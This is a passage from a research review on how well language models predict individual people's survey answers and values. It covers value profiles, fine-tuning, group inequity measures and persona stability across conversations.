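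Two other results support this. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports that an earlier model filled in missing survey answers well but was less accurate on questions that weren't in the survey. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained on people's earlier survey answers and then tested on the same people in new studies. Training increased the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread. But the model became worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from the average on a particular question, and the share of the variation it captured in this way fell from 4.31 to 1.71 percentage points.

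*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) held out World Values Survey questions when training models on the survey, and found that the training erased differences between cultures. Hiding the held-out answers completely is difficult, though. Two of the 21 held-out questions, including one on whether men make better political leaders, are also components of a values index that the prompt gives for each persona, so the model sees a summary partly based on the answers it has to predict.

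### A separate correction for each person

Researchers can also train a model on one person. A survey usually provides only a few dozen answers from each respondent, and a model with many adjustable weights can memorise those without learning anything that carries over to new questions. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aplaud*, deal with this by training in two stages. They first adjust the model on everyone's answers, then fit a much smaller correction for each person. Leaving out scaling factors, the weights for one person are:

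W(person) = W(original) + U × (Σ + C(person)) × Vᵀ + a small personal remainder

The matrices U, Σ and V come from the first stage. U and V contain the main directions in which the survey data changed the model, and Σ sets the strength of each. C(person) can strengthen, weaken or mix these directions for one respondent, but only the remainder can add new ones. With 64 directions, C(person) contains 4,096 numbers for each weight matrix, compared with 524,288 for an earlier method that gives every person a full set of adjustments.

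On American opinion surveys, the smaller correction predicted people's unseen answers at least as well as the earlier method. This could be because people differ mainly along shared dimensions, or because 20 to 40 answers are too few to support a more detailed model of each person. Either way, the first stage has already learned how answers correlate across the population. To find out how much the personal stage captures about an individual, researchers would need to predict one respondent's answers using another's correction and measure how much accuracy falls.

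### More answers in the prompt do not always help

GPT-4o improved slowly as its prompt grew from 50 statements to 200. *ValueSim* (Du, Ye and colleagues, 2025) went further, giving four models 232 of a respondent's survey answers at once. It tested them on 100 people from the World Values Survey and measured how far the predictions were from the real answers, as a fraction of the scale. Random guessing had an error of 0.507. With all 232 answers in the prompt, GPT-3.5, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B had errors between 0.45 and 0.48, only slightly better than guessing. DeepSeek-V3 had an error of 0.355.

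Three of the models predicted better when they saw only the three answers closest in meaning to the new question, instead of all 232. GPT-3.5's error fell from 0.465 to 0.336, and DeepSeek-V3's from 0.355 to 0.304. Qwen was the exception, with its error rising from 0.477 to 0.544. We would expect the improvement if a model answers by finding a relevant statement and has trouble finding it in a long list. If these three models had combined all 232 answers into an accurate picture of the person, removing 229 of them should have made the predictions worse.

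The order changed again when Du and colleagues turned the answers into a life story and had the model reason about it in several steps. Errors fell to between 0.26 and 0.31, and more information now helped consistently, though most of the improvement came from roughly the first hundred answers. So the number of statements a model can use depends on how the prompt presents them. This study also has no majority baseline, and its models are older and mostly small, so it can't show that the better method captures individuals.

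Assistant training may be another reason why models make poor use of examples, according to Sorensen and colleagues. Across 76 comparisons on tasks such as predicting a person's opinions, it significantly lowered accuracy in 35 and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning with examples in the prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. This may be because a model can often work out the one correct answer on an ordinary test without the examples, but to predict a person's opinion it has to rely on the examples rather than its default predictions.

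In the table above, assistant training lowered Gemma's accuracy on the World Values Survey by less than two points, but it also made the model far too confident. The typical probability it gave to a respondent's real answer fell from about 22% to less than 2% (geometric averages, calculated from the study's loss figures). Spectrum Tuning, which starts from the model as it was before assistant training, raised the figure from 22% to 26%. For anyone who samples answers from a persona, overconfidence matters more than whether the single most likely answer is right, because an overconfident model will almost never give answers that it wrongly treats as very unlikely.

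GPT-4o and most other models people use have had assistant training. Some of their weakness on IndieValueCatalog may come from this training, and a larger model with the same assistant training might have the same problem.

### Easy topics and hard ones

Some topics are easier to predict than others, but their ranking depends on the scoring method. With the life-story method, GPT-3.5 chose exactly the right option on 17.3% of questions about technology, its lowest score for any topic, and on 52.6% of questions about happiness. Yet its average error on technology was slightly smaller than its average error overall. Questions with long scales produce many near misses, so exact accuracy partly depends on how many options a topic's questions have. Questions about happiness, morality and religion were fairly easy on both measures.

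Ahn and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring how much of the difference between people a model can predict. On ten questions about support for government policies in the *Twin-2K-500* data, people's stable views on particular questions accounted for 55.7% of the variation around the average answer, and the model captured 13.4 percentage points of it. On 29 questions from other tasks, the stable part was nearly as large, at 49.7%, but the model captured only 0.4 points. Political opinions may be easier to predict because someone's view on one policy is a good clue to their view on another, and the internet has many examples of people who hold both.

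Wang and colleagues gave models the demographic record of each respondent to a survey about economic inequality. The typical model reproduced 76% of the real differences between groups in people's circumstances, such as savings and debts, but only 22% of the differences in attitudes. The regression reproduced 92% and 77% respectively, so attitudes were somewhat harder to predict from the same information, but that explains only a small part of the models' difficulty with them. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a profile of values, because attitudes are much closer to values than savings are.

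### Unequal accuracy across groups

A model can also be more accurate for some kinds of people than for others. Jiang and colleagues measure this with what they call the Value Inequity Index. For each demographic dimension, such as income, they calculate the model's accuracy for every group and take the standard deviation of those figures. The index is the average over all dimensions:

inequity index = (1/K) × sum over the K dimensions of SD(accuracy for each group)

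Suppose a model is 66%, 63% and 60% accurate for three income groups, and 63% accurate for both men and women. The standard deviations are 2.4 and 0, so the index is their average, 1.2 points. A lower index is better. The paper's text gives 13 dimensions, but a table in its appendix lists 16.

The index doesn't measure overall accuracy, so a model that is wrong equally often about everyone gets a perfect score of 0. Small groups can also raise the index by chance. If accuracy varies by 8 points from person to person, the average for a group of 16 people will typically be off by 2 points by chance. Some groups are also easier to predict because their members agree with one another more, and even the majority baseline would be more accurate for them. Calculating the index for the baseline as well would show how much of the inequality comes from the model.

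*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), a much larger study, also found that accuracy varied geographically. Four models estimated the life satisfaction of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents from each of 64 countries, using facts such as age, education, health and how much freedom each person felt they had. With 1,000 people per country, chance is a much less likely explanation for the differences than it would be in a test on 800 people worldwide.

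### How much room is left

The trained Llama predicted 74.7% of the coarse answers correctly. We can't tell how many of the others a better model could have predicted, because each respondent in the World Values Survey answered only once. On the American social survey and the *Twin-2K-500* questions, people reproduced about 81% of their own answers when asked again. If the coarse questions were no more reliable than that, 74.7% would be close to the limit. But people are probably more consistent on the coarse questions, because merging "strongly agree" with "agree" removes many small changes of mind.

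Jiang and colleagues used one prompt wording and set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. Other wordings could give different results. When Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a single answer to World Values Survey questions, its accuracy was 23.6%. When they asked for a probability for each option and took the most probable one, accuracy was 27.7%. That 4.1-point difference is larger than GPT-4o's gain when its prompt grew from 50 statements to 200. The questions in IndieValueCatalog are also fixed and multiple-choice, so a high score wouldn't show that a model could explain A's reasons or apply A's values to a situation the survey doesn't cover.

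### Models from 2025 and 2026

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B date from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the IndieValueCatalog test with models from 2025 or 2026. The most similar later studies use different information or different questions.

Chen and colleagues gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only demographic facts. Sonnet predicted 23.6% of answers exactly, compared with 38.8% for the demographic lookup table. Many of Sonnet's mistakes were near misses on long scales, so the gap in average error was much smaller, at 1.84 scale points for Sonnet and 1.74 for the table. The models still misrepresented how people answer, but by less than the exact scores imply.

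In September 2026, *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (2026) used six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, to predict the life satisfaction of 93,901 World Values Survey respondents. The predictions largely preserved how satisfaction varies with people's social and economic position, but they were much less spread out than the real answers. A model will produce this pattern if it bases its predictions on the tendency of richer and healthier people to be more satisfied. It gives people in similar circumstances similar scores, so it misses poor people who are satisfied and rich people who are not.

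*Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) represents each of 2,594 American respondents to the World Values Survey by their answers to 100 questions, and does the same for 5,453 respondents to an American election study. The simulated samples matched how people answered the questions, but the simulated respondents did not match the real ones. Comparing whole sets of answers is a stricter test than checking each question separately, because believable answers can still combine into a person who resembles no real respondent.

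Wang and colleagues tested the newest models to be given a person's own answers in the prompt, adding GPT-4.1, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5 to their eleven open-weight models. When the prompt already included eight of a respondent's answers, adding 15 demographic facts reduced the open-weight models' error on individual predictions by only 3% in one survey and 1% in the other. The reduction was even smaller when the prompt included more answers. The models may have relied on the person's answers and made little use of the demographic facts.

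A further experiment contradicts that conclusion, at least for differences between groups. Wang and colleagues kept each person's own eight answers in the prompt but replaced the demographic facts with a stranger's. In reality, people earning at least $100,000 were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks, bonds or mutual funds outside a retirement account than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. The gap in the typical model's predictions was 51 points when the researchers grouped them by the false income in the prompt. It was 2 points when they grouped the same predictions by the respondents' real incomes, so the eight genuine answers had almost no influence on its predictions for this question.

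Following the label is partly reasonable, because income predicts stock ownership better than eight opinions do, and the model had no way to detect that the stated income was false. The regression shows how much weight the answers should have received. It also followed the false labels, but when the researchers grouped its predictions by people's real characteristics, it still reproduced 27% of the real group differences in that survey, compared with 12% for the typical language model.

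Larger and newer models show signs of progress. When predicting individual answers, GPT-4.1 and GPT-6.1 Terra gained about twice as much from a respondent's own demographic record as the typical open-weight model did. When estimating how the whole sample would answer, GPT-6.1 Terra also gained much more from the correct record than from a stranger's, while most open-weight models gained about equally from either. With the correct record, the best models reproduced about 60% of the real differences between groups, compared with 82% for the regression. But the regression needs other people's answers to the same question, so it can't replace the language model for a question that no survey has asked.

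## Whether a written profile keeps what the examples contain

Researchers can have one model write a short description of Person A's values and another predict A's answers from it, instead of giving a model fifty separate statements about A. People can read the description and A could correct it, which they can't do with what a model infers from a long prompt but doesn't write down. However, the description may omit details that distinguish A from similar people, or add guesses that A's answers don't support.

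*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the information in the examples a written profile loses. Taylor Sorensen also led the work on Spectrum Tuning.

### From ratings to a description and back

The first model, the encoder, reads some of a person's ratings, for example of how toxic conversations are, and lists values or beliefs the person may hold. It is instructed to list general beliefs that could apply in other situations, and it is allowed to speculate. The second model, the decoder, receives this list and a new item, but not the ratings, and gives a probability for each possible answer. The researchers then checked these probabilities against the person's held-out ratings.

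They tried three encoders without training them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro performed best. They trained the decoder, Gemma 2 9B, on half of the people and tested it on the other half. For comparison, they trained other decoders that received up to 32 of a person's raw ratings, the person's demographic facts, or nothing about the person. A decoder that receives nothing learns how people in general answer, so it serves as a majority baseline that also reflects how divided people are.

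The measure is the decoder's loss, which is higher when the decoder gave a low probability to the person's real answer:

loss = −ln(probability of the real answer)

usable information = average loss without the profile − average loss with it

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Suppose A has answered two held-out questions, and the decoders give these probabilities to A's real answers:

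| What the decoder sees | Question 1 | Question 2 | Average loss | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about A | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| A's profile | 80% | 40% | 0.570 | 0.123 |
| A's raw ratings | 80% | 50% | 0.458 | 0.235 |

The profile improves the decoder's prediction on the first question but worsens it on the second, which cancels nearly half of the gain. It keeps just over half (0.123/0.235) of the information in the raw ratings.

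In ordinary information theory, a summary can't contain more information about A than the record it came from. But it can contain more usable information, which depends on what a particular decoder can extract. A summary might state plainly something that the decoder couldn't infer from the ratings.

### What the profiles kept

Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets and put most weight on the four large ones. These four contain Americans' answers to 77 survey questions, judgements of whether online comments are offensive, toxicity ratings of 990 chatbot conversations, and moral judgements of everyday actions.

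| Usable information, in nats | Demographics | Written profile | Raw ratings | Share kept by profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinions | 0.128 | 0.117 | 0.158 | 74% |
| Offensive comments | 0.003 | 0.060 | 0.079 | 76% |
| Toxic conversations | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.105 | 71% |
| Moral judgements | none available | 0.286 | 0.305 | 94% |

On US opinions, accuracy rose from 52.0% with no personal information to 60.3% with a profile and 62.3% with raw ratings. This beat a majority baseline, which GPT-4o never did on IndieValueCatalog. But the decoder was trained on other people's answers to the same 77 questions, so, like the IndieValueReasoners, it was predicting answers for new people, but not to new questions.

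Demographic facts did slightly better than profiles on US opinions and contributed almost nothing elsewhere. The US result is due to politics, since ideology alone contributed 0.091 nats, while sex, education and income contributed 0.002 each. Calling oneself a conservative is arguably already a statement of values, so this result only weakly supports predicting opinions from demographics in the usual sense.

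In the moral judgement dataset, each "rater" is a single value, right or duty, and its ratings are the verdicts it would support, so the 94% doesn't apply to people. The encoder only has to name one thing. Giving the decoder the value's actual name raised usable information to 0.358 nats, more than 32 raw ratings provided. A short, correct description can therefore be better than many examples, at least when all the ratings follow from one value, right or duty.

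The other percentages somewhat overstate how much the profiles keep. According to the study's notes on its method, the encoder read all the ratings set aside for it, while the decoder for raw ratings saw at most 32, or 16 for toxic conversations. Each person in the toxicity data gave about 400 ratings, so the encoder read around 200 on average. The resulting profile was worth 0.074 nats, less than the 0.089 that the decoder got from just eight ratings. A profile was worth the same as eight ratings on US opinions, and between four and eight on offensive comments.

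Weaker encoders lost even more of what the examples contain. Toxicity profiles written by two smaller Gemma models made predictions worse than giving the decoder no information about the person. In one of the two small datasets, people explained their opinions in their own words. Raw examples helped a decoder predict these explanations, but profiles did not help significantly, perhaps because a list of values omits how someone writes.

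### Individuals or a few common types

A profile could predict A's ratings well just by describing a large group that A belongs to. To test how well a few shared profiles can predict people's ratings, the researchers took 100 of the written profiles and measured how well each one predicted every person's ratings. They then searched for the two, four or eight profiles that predicted best when each person was matched to the one that fitted them best. They matched each new person to the profile that best predicted that person's first set of ratings.

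| Share of usable information kept | 2 shared profiles | 4 shared profiles | 8 shared profiles | Own profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US opinions | 51% or 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| Toxic conversations | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Offensive comments | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| Moral judgements | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

Two profiles shared by everyone capture more than half of the information in the raw ratings about US opinions and toxicity. For US opinions, the paper reports 51% in its text and 56% in its detailed results. Eight shared profiles predict at least as well as a profile written for each person.

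The way the two methods choose a description probably explains part of the result, since it would be strange if a description written for someone else really fitted A better than A's own. The encoder writes one profile from A's ratings without testing it, while the clustering method tries several descriptions and keeps the one that predicts A's ratings best. If the encoder wrote several profiles of A and the researchers kept the best predictor, individual profiles might predict better than the shared descriptions.

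The raw ratings also contain information that eight types don't capture. The gap is 0.037 nats on US opinions, nearly a quarter of the total, but only 7% of the total on toxic conversations.

The two types for US opinions largely match the political divide, since one consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of liberals. The toxicity types cut across demographic groups. One description begins with "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior", and the other with strong reactions to hate speech. The two types may differ in little more than how readily people call something toxic, much as high and low raters differ on Schwartz's questionnaires. Giving the decoder only the share of conversations that A called toxic would show how much of the profile's usefulness comes from this tendency. Readers can't check the descriptions of the political types, because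 the appendix prints the toxicity descriptions under US opinions too, presumably by mistake.

Offensive comments provide the best evidence that profiles capture individuals. For these comments, personal profiles kept 76% of the information, while eight types kept only 46% and each demographic fact kept far less than either.

### Changing the profile

If the decoder uses a profile as a description of values, a different profile should change its predictions in a way that makes sense. For each item, Sorensen and colleagues chose the two profiles out of 100 whose predictions differed most and asked Gemini to match the profiles with the predictions. Gemini was right 92% to 96% of the time on the large datasets, where guessing would give 50%. For instance, the decoder gave a 92% chance that someone with a strong belief in individual liberty would call refusing a vaccine moral, and a 94% chance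 that someone who puts the collective good first would call it immoral.

This shows that the decoder responds to the meaning of the words. It doesn't show that A could correct one line of a profile and change only the predictions that depend on it, because the test swaps whole profiles and uses the most extreme pairs. A decoder that relied on stereotypes of libertarians would also pass the test. The researchers leave open how decoders handle conflicting values in one profile, which matters because the encoder writes such profiles. For example, one toxicity description combines sensitivity to unintended harm with putting intention before impact.

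The trained decoders were also well calibrated: answers they gave a 70% probability were correct about 70% of the time. But calibration isn't evidence that a decoder has information about individuals, because a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is also calibrated. The study's decoders for other kinds of information were about as well calibrated as those for profiles. When the researchers used profiles to predict which items people would disagree about, the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation in agreement.

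### Profiles from two halves of one person's answers

A profile can predict well and still describe A wrongly. If A opposes immigration because of an attachment to tradition, a profile that attributes the view to worries about wages will often give the same predictions. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values can fit the same ratings, and that which one the encoder produces may be arbitrary.

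Psychologists have a standard check for this kind of problem, split-half reliability. For profiles, it would mean dividing A's answers into two halves at random, writing a profile from each, and comparing the two. If tradition is A's top value in one profile and economic security is in the other, at least one of them is unreliable, however well both predict. Sorensen and colleagues leave the effect of choosing different ratings to future work, and nobody appears to have published a direct split-half test of written profiles.

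Such a test would need its own baseline, because two profiles might agree for reasons unrelated to A. Models tend to make people more consistent than they are. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2025) found that simulated people answered related questions more consistently than real people on 16 of 18 psychological measures, with an average reliability of .87 compared with .75. If an encoder fills gaps with the same typical combinations for everyone, A's two profiles will resemble B's as well as each other. The test would therefore need to show that A's two profiles resemble each other more than either resembles B's.

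The closest evidence comes from *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), which collected 79 private chat logs from 18 people and had a model rate the conversations for Schwartz's ten values. The study built a separate profile for each of a person's relationships, then used the profiles to guess which relationship a held-out conversation came from. The odds of a correct guess were twice what chance would give, so for someone with four relationships, the guess would be right 40% of the time instead of 25%. This suggests that profiles carry over to new conversations in the same relationship, but only weakly.

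The differences between relationships also matched the ones participants had described before seeing any results. Two profiles of A might therefore disagree because A expresses different values to a parent and to a colleague. Splitting the material into random halves would mix the relationships and hide this, so a good study would also divide it by relationship or topic.

*AI and My Values* (2026) compares the values a model inferred from a person's casual chats with the person's own questionnaire answers. The two agreed moderately, but in a blind comparison 75% of participants thought the questionnaire represented them better. For one participant, the model rated the importance of national security 2 out of 6, apparently because the chats hadn't covered it. The participant had rated it 5. An encoder given only half of A's answers could make the same mistake about any topic in the other half.

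A related test, *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026), derives a persona from conversations and checks whether its self-description matches its questionnaire and open-ended answers. This can reveal a persona that contradicts itself, but because it uses only one profile per person, the test would miss a consistent misreading of A.

### When a summary beats the full record

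In the Value Profiles study, raw ratings were always more informative than written profiles for real people in the large datasets. Work from 2026 more often finds written profiles more informative, mainly because the models making the predictions have had no special training.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues, 2026) turned respondents' answers to ten World Values Survey items into one-sentence descriptions. It then had models answer 35 other questions as personas made from these sentences, and compared the average answers for ten countries with the real averages. The sentences led to smaller errors than the same answers given as raw examples. A trained decoder can learn what a raw rating implies, but an untrained model may need a sentence that states it. The sentences also restate each answer separately instead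 of condensing them, so less information can be lost.

These descriptions were more accurate when the model that wrote them was told to block unwarranted inferences, for example from opposition to homosexuality to conservative views in general. This should help with people who combine views in unusual ways, such as a religious supporter of immigration. But Abels and colleagues measured only national averages, not predictions for individuals.

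For individuals, most of the evidence comes from the *Twin-2K-500* data, where each person's full record is about 30,000 tokens long. Peng and colleagues offer a summary of about 3,000 tokens as an efficient alternative. It replaces whole sets of answers with scores, such as an extraversion score at the 26th percentile. A percentile adds information about how the person compares with others, which isn't in the person's own answers.

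Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) note in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* that earlier results on shortening a record are mixed. Park and colleagues found that summarising interviews barely reduced accuracy, while a summary of the *Twin-2K-500* record did worse than the full record. Ye and colleagues tested whether a better structure helps. They had a model turn each person's record into a profile divided into background, decision procedure (how the person reasons) and evaluation (what the person prefers and prioritises). Two small versions of GPT-5.4 then predicted 100 people's answers from this profile, from the full record, or from an unstructured profile of the same length.

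The structured profile was more accurate than the full record, by 1.27 percentage points for one model and 1.19 for the other. Its advantage over the unstructured profile was 1.05 points for one model and a statistically insignificant 0.57 for the other. The unstructured profile was therefore at most about half a point better than the full record, so shortening the record alone helped little. Letting the writer speculate more freely did not significantly improve accuracy, and deleting the headings made no detectable difference.

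Most of the improvement came from the evaluation part, which is the closest to a value profile, and from one task, deciding whether the person would buy a product at a given price. That task supplies 40 of the 120 scored answers. When the researchers weighted all 17 tasks equally, the structured profile beat the full record for only one of the two models, and adding the evaluation part no longer helped overall. It raised accuracy on purchases by about 3 points but lowered it by 7 and 11 points on two questions about whether people persist with something because they have already paid for it (the sunk cost effect). Information about what someone likes may interfere with predicting how that person reasons.

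Choosing information for each question seems to work better than writing one profile for all purposes. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) studied advice on personal dilemmas, using 152 real people's scores on Schwartz's 19 values. The researchers multiplied each value's importance to the person by its relevance to the dilemma, and put only the top two values in the prompt, along with any relevant values the person considered unimportant. The advice reflected the person's priorities better than when the prompt described all 19. The study measured how well the advice fit the person, not how well the model predicted anyone's answers, but its result agrees with *ValueSim*, where three relevant answers were usually more useful than 232. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) combines the approaches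 by adding retrieved past answers to a written profile.

Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026), in *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, automated the choice of traits for the purchasing task. A model read the product questions, proposed six traits that might matter, and looked for evidence of each in people's other answers. The procedure kept two traits, spending restraint and a taste for distinctive brands, which together use only seven survey answers. It also wrote a rule for when each trait should affect a purchase. It learned the traits and rules from 20 people and 20 products, and was then tested on 30 other people and 20 other products.

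Given the seven answers and the rule, the smallest GPT-5.4 model correctly predicted 62.3% of purchase decisions in one survey wave and 62.6% in another. Given the full record, it predicted 57.3% and 55.8%. The full-sized GPT-5.4 reached about 61% with the full record. People made the same decision in both waves 85% of the time. When the model proposed traits without seeing the product questions, accuracy fell by more than 3 points, so a profile written before the questions are known is at a disadvantage. The method also failed outside shopping, on tests of cognitive biases, where none of nine traits led to detectably better predictions than no personal information.

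Even for purchases, most of the accuracy may come from facts about the products. Deng and colleagues trained a simple decision tree on the same 20 people's purchases, using the seven answers and facts about each product. It was right 65.8% of the time, more often than the language model, and its predictions did not change when they gave it other people's answers. A second tree, which used scores for the two traits, was right 68.5% of the time with the correct person's scores and 65.2% with another person's.

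## Whether a simulated person's values stay the same across contexts

A model may read an accurate profile of Person A and still answer differently for A after a conversation about chess. Most tests of this stability use either the model's default values, meaning the answers it gives when the prompt assigns it no character, or an assigned character it already knows from training, such as Gandalf or "an elderly person". Few use a profile inferred from a private person's statements, so it matters which of the three a study tested.

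### Order between people and order within a person

Suppose three personas fill in Schwartz's questionnaire after a chat about grammar and again after a chat about chess. These are their scores for benevolence:

| | After grammar | After chess |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | 5 | 3 |
| Jane | 4 | 2 |
| Tom | 2 | 1 |

Every score falls, but Jack still scores highest and Tom lowest, so rank-order stability is perfect, with a correlation of 1. If Jack had scored 1 after the chess chat and Tom 3, the average would be the same but the order would be reversed, giving a correlation of −1.

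Ipsative stability compares one persona's values with one another. Jack's scores after three chats might look like this:

| | After grammar | After chess | After a poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Tradition | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Power | 2 | 1 | 5 |

Jack's priorities have the same order after the grammar and chess chats (a correlation of 1), but the order is reversed after the poem chat (a correlation of −1 with each of the other two). The average correlation across the three pairs of chats is −0.33.

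Neither measure reflects the drop in Jack's benevolence from 5 to 3. This is not a problem in a study of priorities, where researchers usually subtract each person's average rating anyway, but it matters when predicting exact answers.

### Tolkien's characters after a chat about chess

In 2024, *Stick to your Role!* applied both measures to 21 models from six families. The models played 60 characters from J.R.R. Tolkien's Middle-earth stories and, in a separate test, 50 well-known real people. A second copy of the model played a human user, whose opening message set the topic: grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. After three more messages, the simulated user asked one item from Schwartz's 40-item questionnaire. The researchers asked each item separately after the same chat, so a model couldn't match its answers to earlier ones. With five topics and five repetitions, the Tolkien characters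 alone required 60,000 answers from each model.

| | Rank-order stability (models playing Tolkien characters) | Ipsative stability (models playing no character) |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| People from age 10 to 12 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| People from age 20 to 28 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

When the models played real people, rank-order stability rose to 0.50 for Mixtral and 0.46 for Qwen-72B. The Mixtral, Mistral, Qwen and GPT-3.5 families were consistently more stable than LLaMA-2 and Phi. Size alone didn't explain the difference, because even the largest LLaMA-2 models had low rank-order stability. Assistant training made default values more stable in every model available both with and without it, but it didn't consistently make assigned characters' values more stable. The researchers suspect that training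 a model to behave well makes it harder for the model to play villains.

The human figures come from studies that followed people for two and eight years, while the model figures come from changing only the topic of a short chat. This comparison favours the models, yet all of them had lower rank-order stability than people. Because of this difference in testing, Mixtral's 0.84 doesn't show that its default values are as stable as a person's.

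Some of the instability may be random, since the models sampled their answers and saw the options in a random order. Running the same chat twice would show how much of it comes from the topic. Random variation would also be easy to reduce by averaging over several chats. If two chats correlate at r, the average of k chats has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For Mixtral, averaging five chats would give 2.15/2.72, or 0.79, which is a usable level.

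But longer conversations produced a change that averaging can't remove. As the chats grew from 3 messages to 43, Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters fell from 0.42 to 0.15, while its ipsative stability stayed high. Each character kept a steady order of priorities, but the characters' orders became more alike. Averaging Gandalf's answers over many long chats would give a precise estimate of that shared profile but very little information about how Gandalf's values differ from the other characters'.

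### Compatible and conflicting values in one session

The questionnaire test by Rozen and colleagues measures whether the values a model expresses in a single session combine as they do in people, which is a different kind of consistency. Each model received all 57 items in one prompt, so it could use its earlier answers when writing later ones. This makes coherence easier than in *Stick to your Role!*, and coherence within one session doesn't guarantee the same answers in the next.

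Given only the questionnaire, models tended to give nearly the same answers every time or to contradict themselves on items about the same value. The researchers then added a name, demographic facts, a short persona written by the model, or a "value anchor" (an instruction to answer as someone who cares about one particular thing). The table shows how far the resulting pattern of correlations was from the human one at temperature 0.7. Lower numbers mean a closer match.

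| | Bare questionnaire | Name | Demographic facts | Written persona | Value anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Value anchoring was the most reliable method, though not always the best. The average ranking of values was much easier to get right. For many combinations of model and prompt, the model's average ranking correlated above 0.8 with the human ranking, which puts benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A model can thus reproduce what people value on average without producing believable individuals.

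This result comes closest, among those on stability and coherence, to showing a model infer a profile from an example. The anchors came from another questionnaire, so the model couldn't copy them, and one phrase about nature changed its answers on the 18 other values. But the answers followed the typical human pattern, so they aren't evidence that a model could represent someone with an unusual combination of values.

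Even this generalisation depends on how the prompt expresses the value. In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) added single words such as "universalism" to the items of the 21-item questionnaire. The names of unrelated values changed the answers more than the name of the relevant one did. Unlike the anchor, a single word doesn't indicate that the respondent holds the value, which may explain the difference.

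### Rewording, answer options and length

Moore and colleagues mainly studied models' default values, using about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across rewordings of a question, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended versions, and translations into four languages. Models with at least 34 billion parameters were fairly consistent across all four comparisons, but less so on controversial topics, such as euthanasia, than on uncontroversial ones, such as Thanksgiving.

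The researchers also asked 165 people some of the questions. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and about 0.46 is a complete reversal, people averaged 0.29 across related questions, while Llama 3 averaged 0.19. But this comparison favours the models, because the researchers had the probability a model gave to each option but only a single choice from each person. A model that moves from 55% to 45% support is scored as barely changing, while an equally undecided person who switches options is scored as reversing completely.

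Smaller models did much worse in a later test. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (Du, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, asking each question ten times with an identical prompt. The questions came from the 40-item questionnaire and 1,613 dilemmas in which two values conflict. The table gives the share of questions on which a model changed its answer at least once.

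| | Questionnaire | Choice of value in dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4-9B | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.6% |

The questionnaire figures look worse partly because the questionnaire has six options, so a move from 5 to 6 counts as a change, whereas the dilemmas have two. Mistral's perfect score is also misleading, because getting the same answer to a repeated prompt is weak evidence that the answer will stay the same when the prompt changes. After small changes to the wording, spelling or options, Mistral kept only about 21% of its questionnaire answers. When it answered in its own words, it took the same position all ten times on just 10% of the items, though models sometimes repeated the question without taking a position.

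Some changes had nothing to do with values. Llama-3-8B tended to choose whichever option came second, so reordering the options changed about half of its choices in the dilemmas. When a second copy of the model argued for the other option, it switched its choice in 91.9% of dilemmas after one round. The models' stated confidence was only weakly related to how stable their answers were.

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested whether a model's value priorities change with the length of its answers. They inferred each model's priorities among 301 values from its choices in 1,360 everyday dilemmas. They then asked for longer answers with 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with the model's preferred values first, and inferred its priorities again from the order of the arguments. In five families of small models, the priorities inferred from the choices were only weakly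 related to those inferred from the longer answers. Answers with 10 and 20 arguments agreed better with each other than either did with the five-argument answers. Assistant training modestly improved consistency.

Some of the disagreement may come from the method, since choosing between two actions reveals priorities very differently from ordering a list of arguments. People might also put the most persuasive argument first instead of the one closest to their own values. Without human answers to the same tasks, we can't tell how much disagreement would be normal for a person.

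### Drift over long conversations

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from the character it started with. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites earlier work in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews a common explanation, which is that the persona instruction makes up less of the text the model attends to as the conversation grows.

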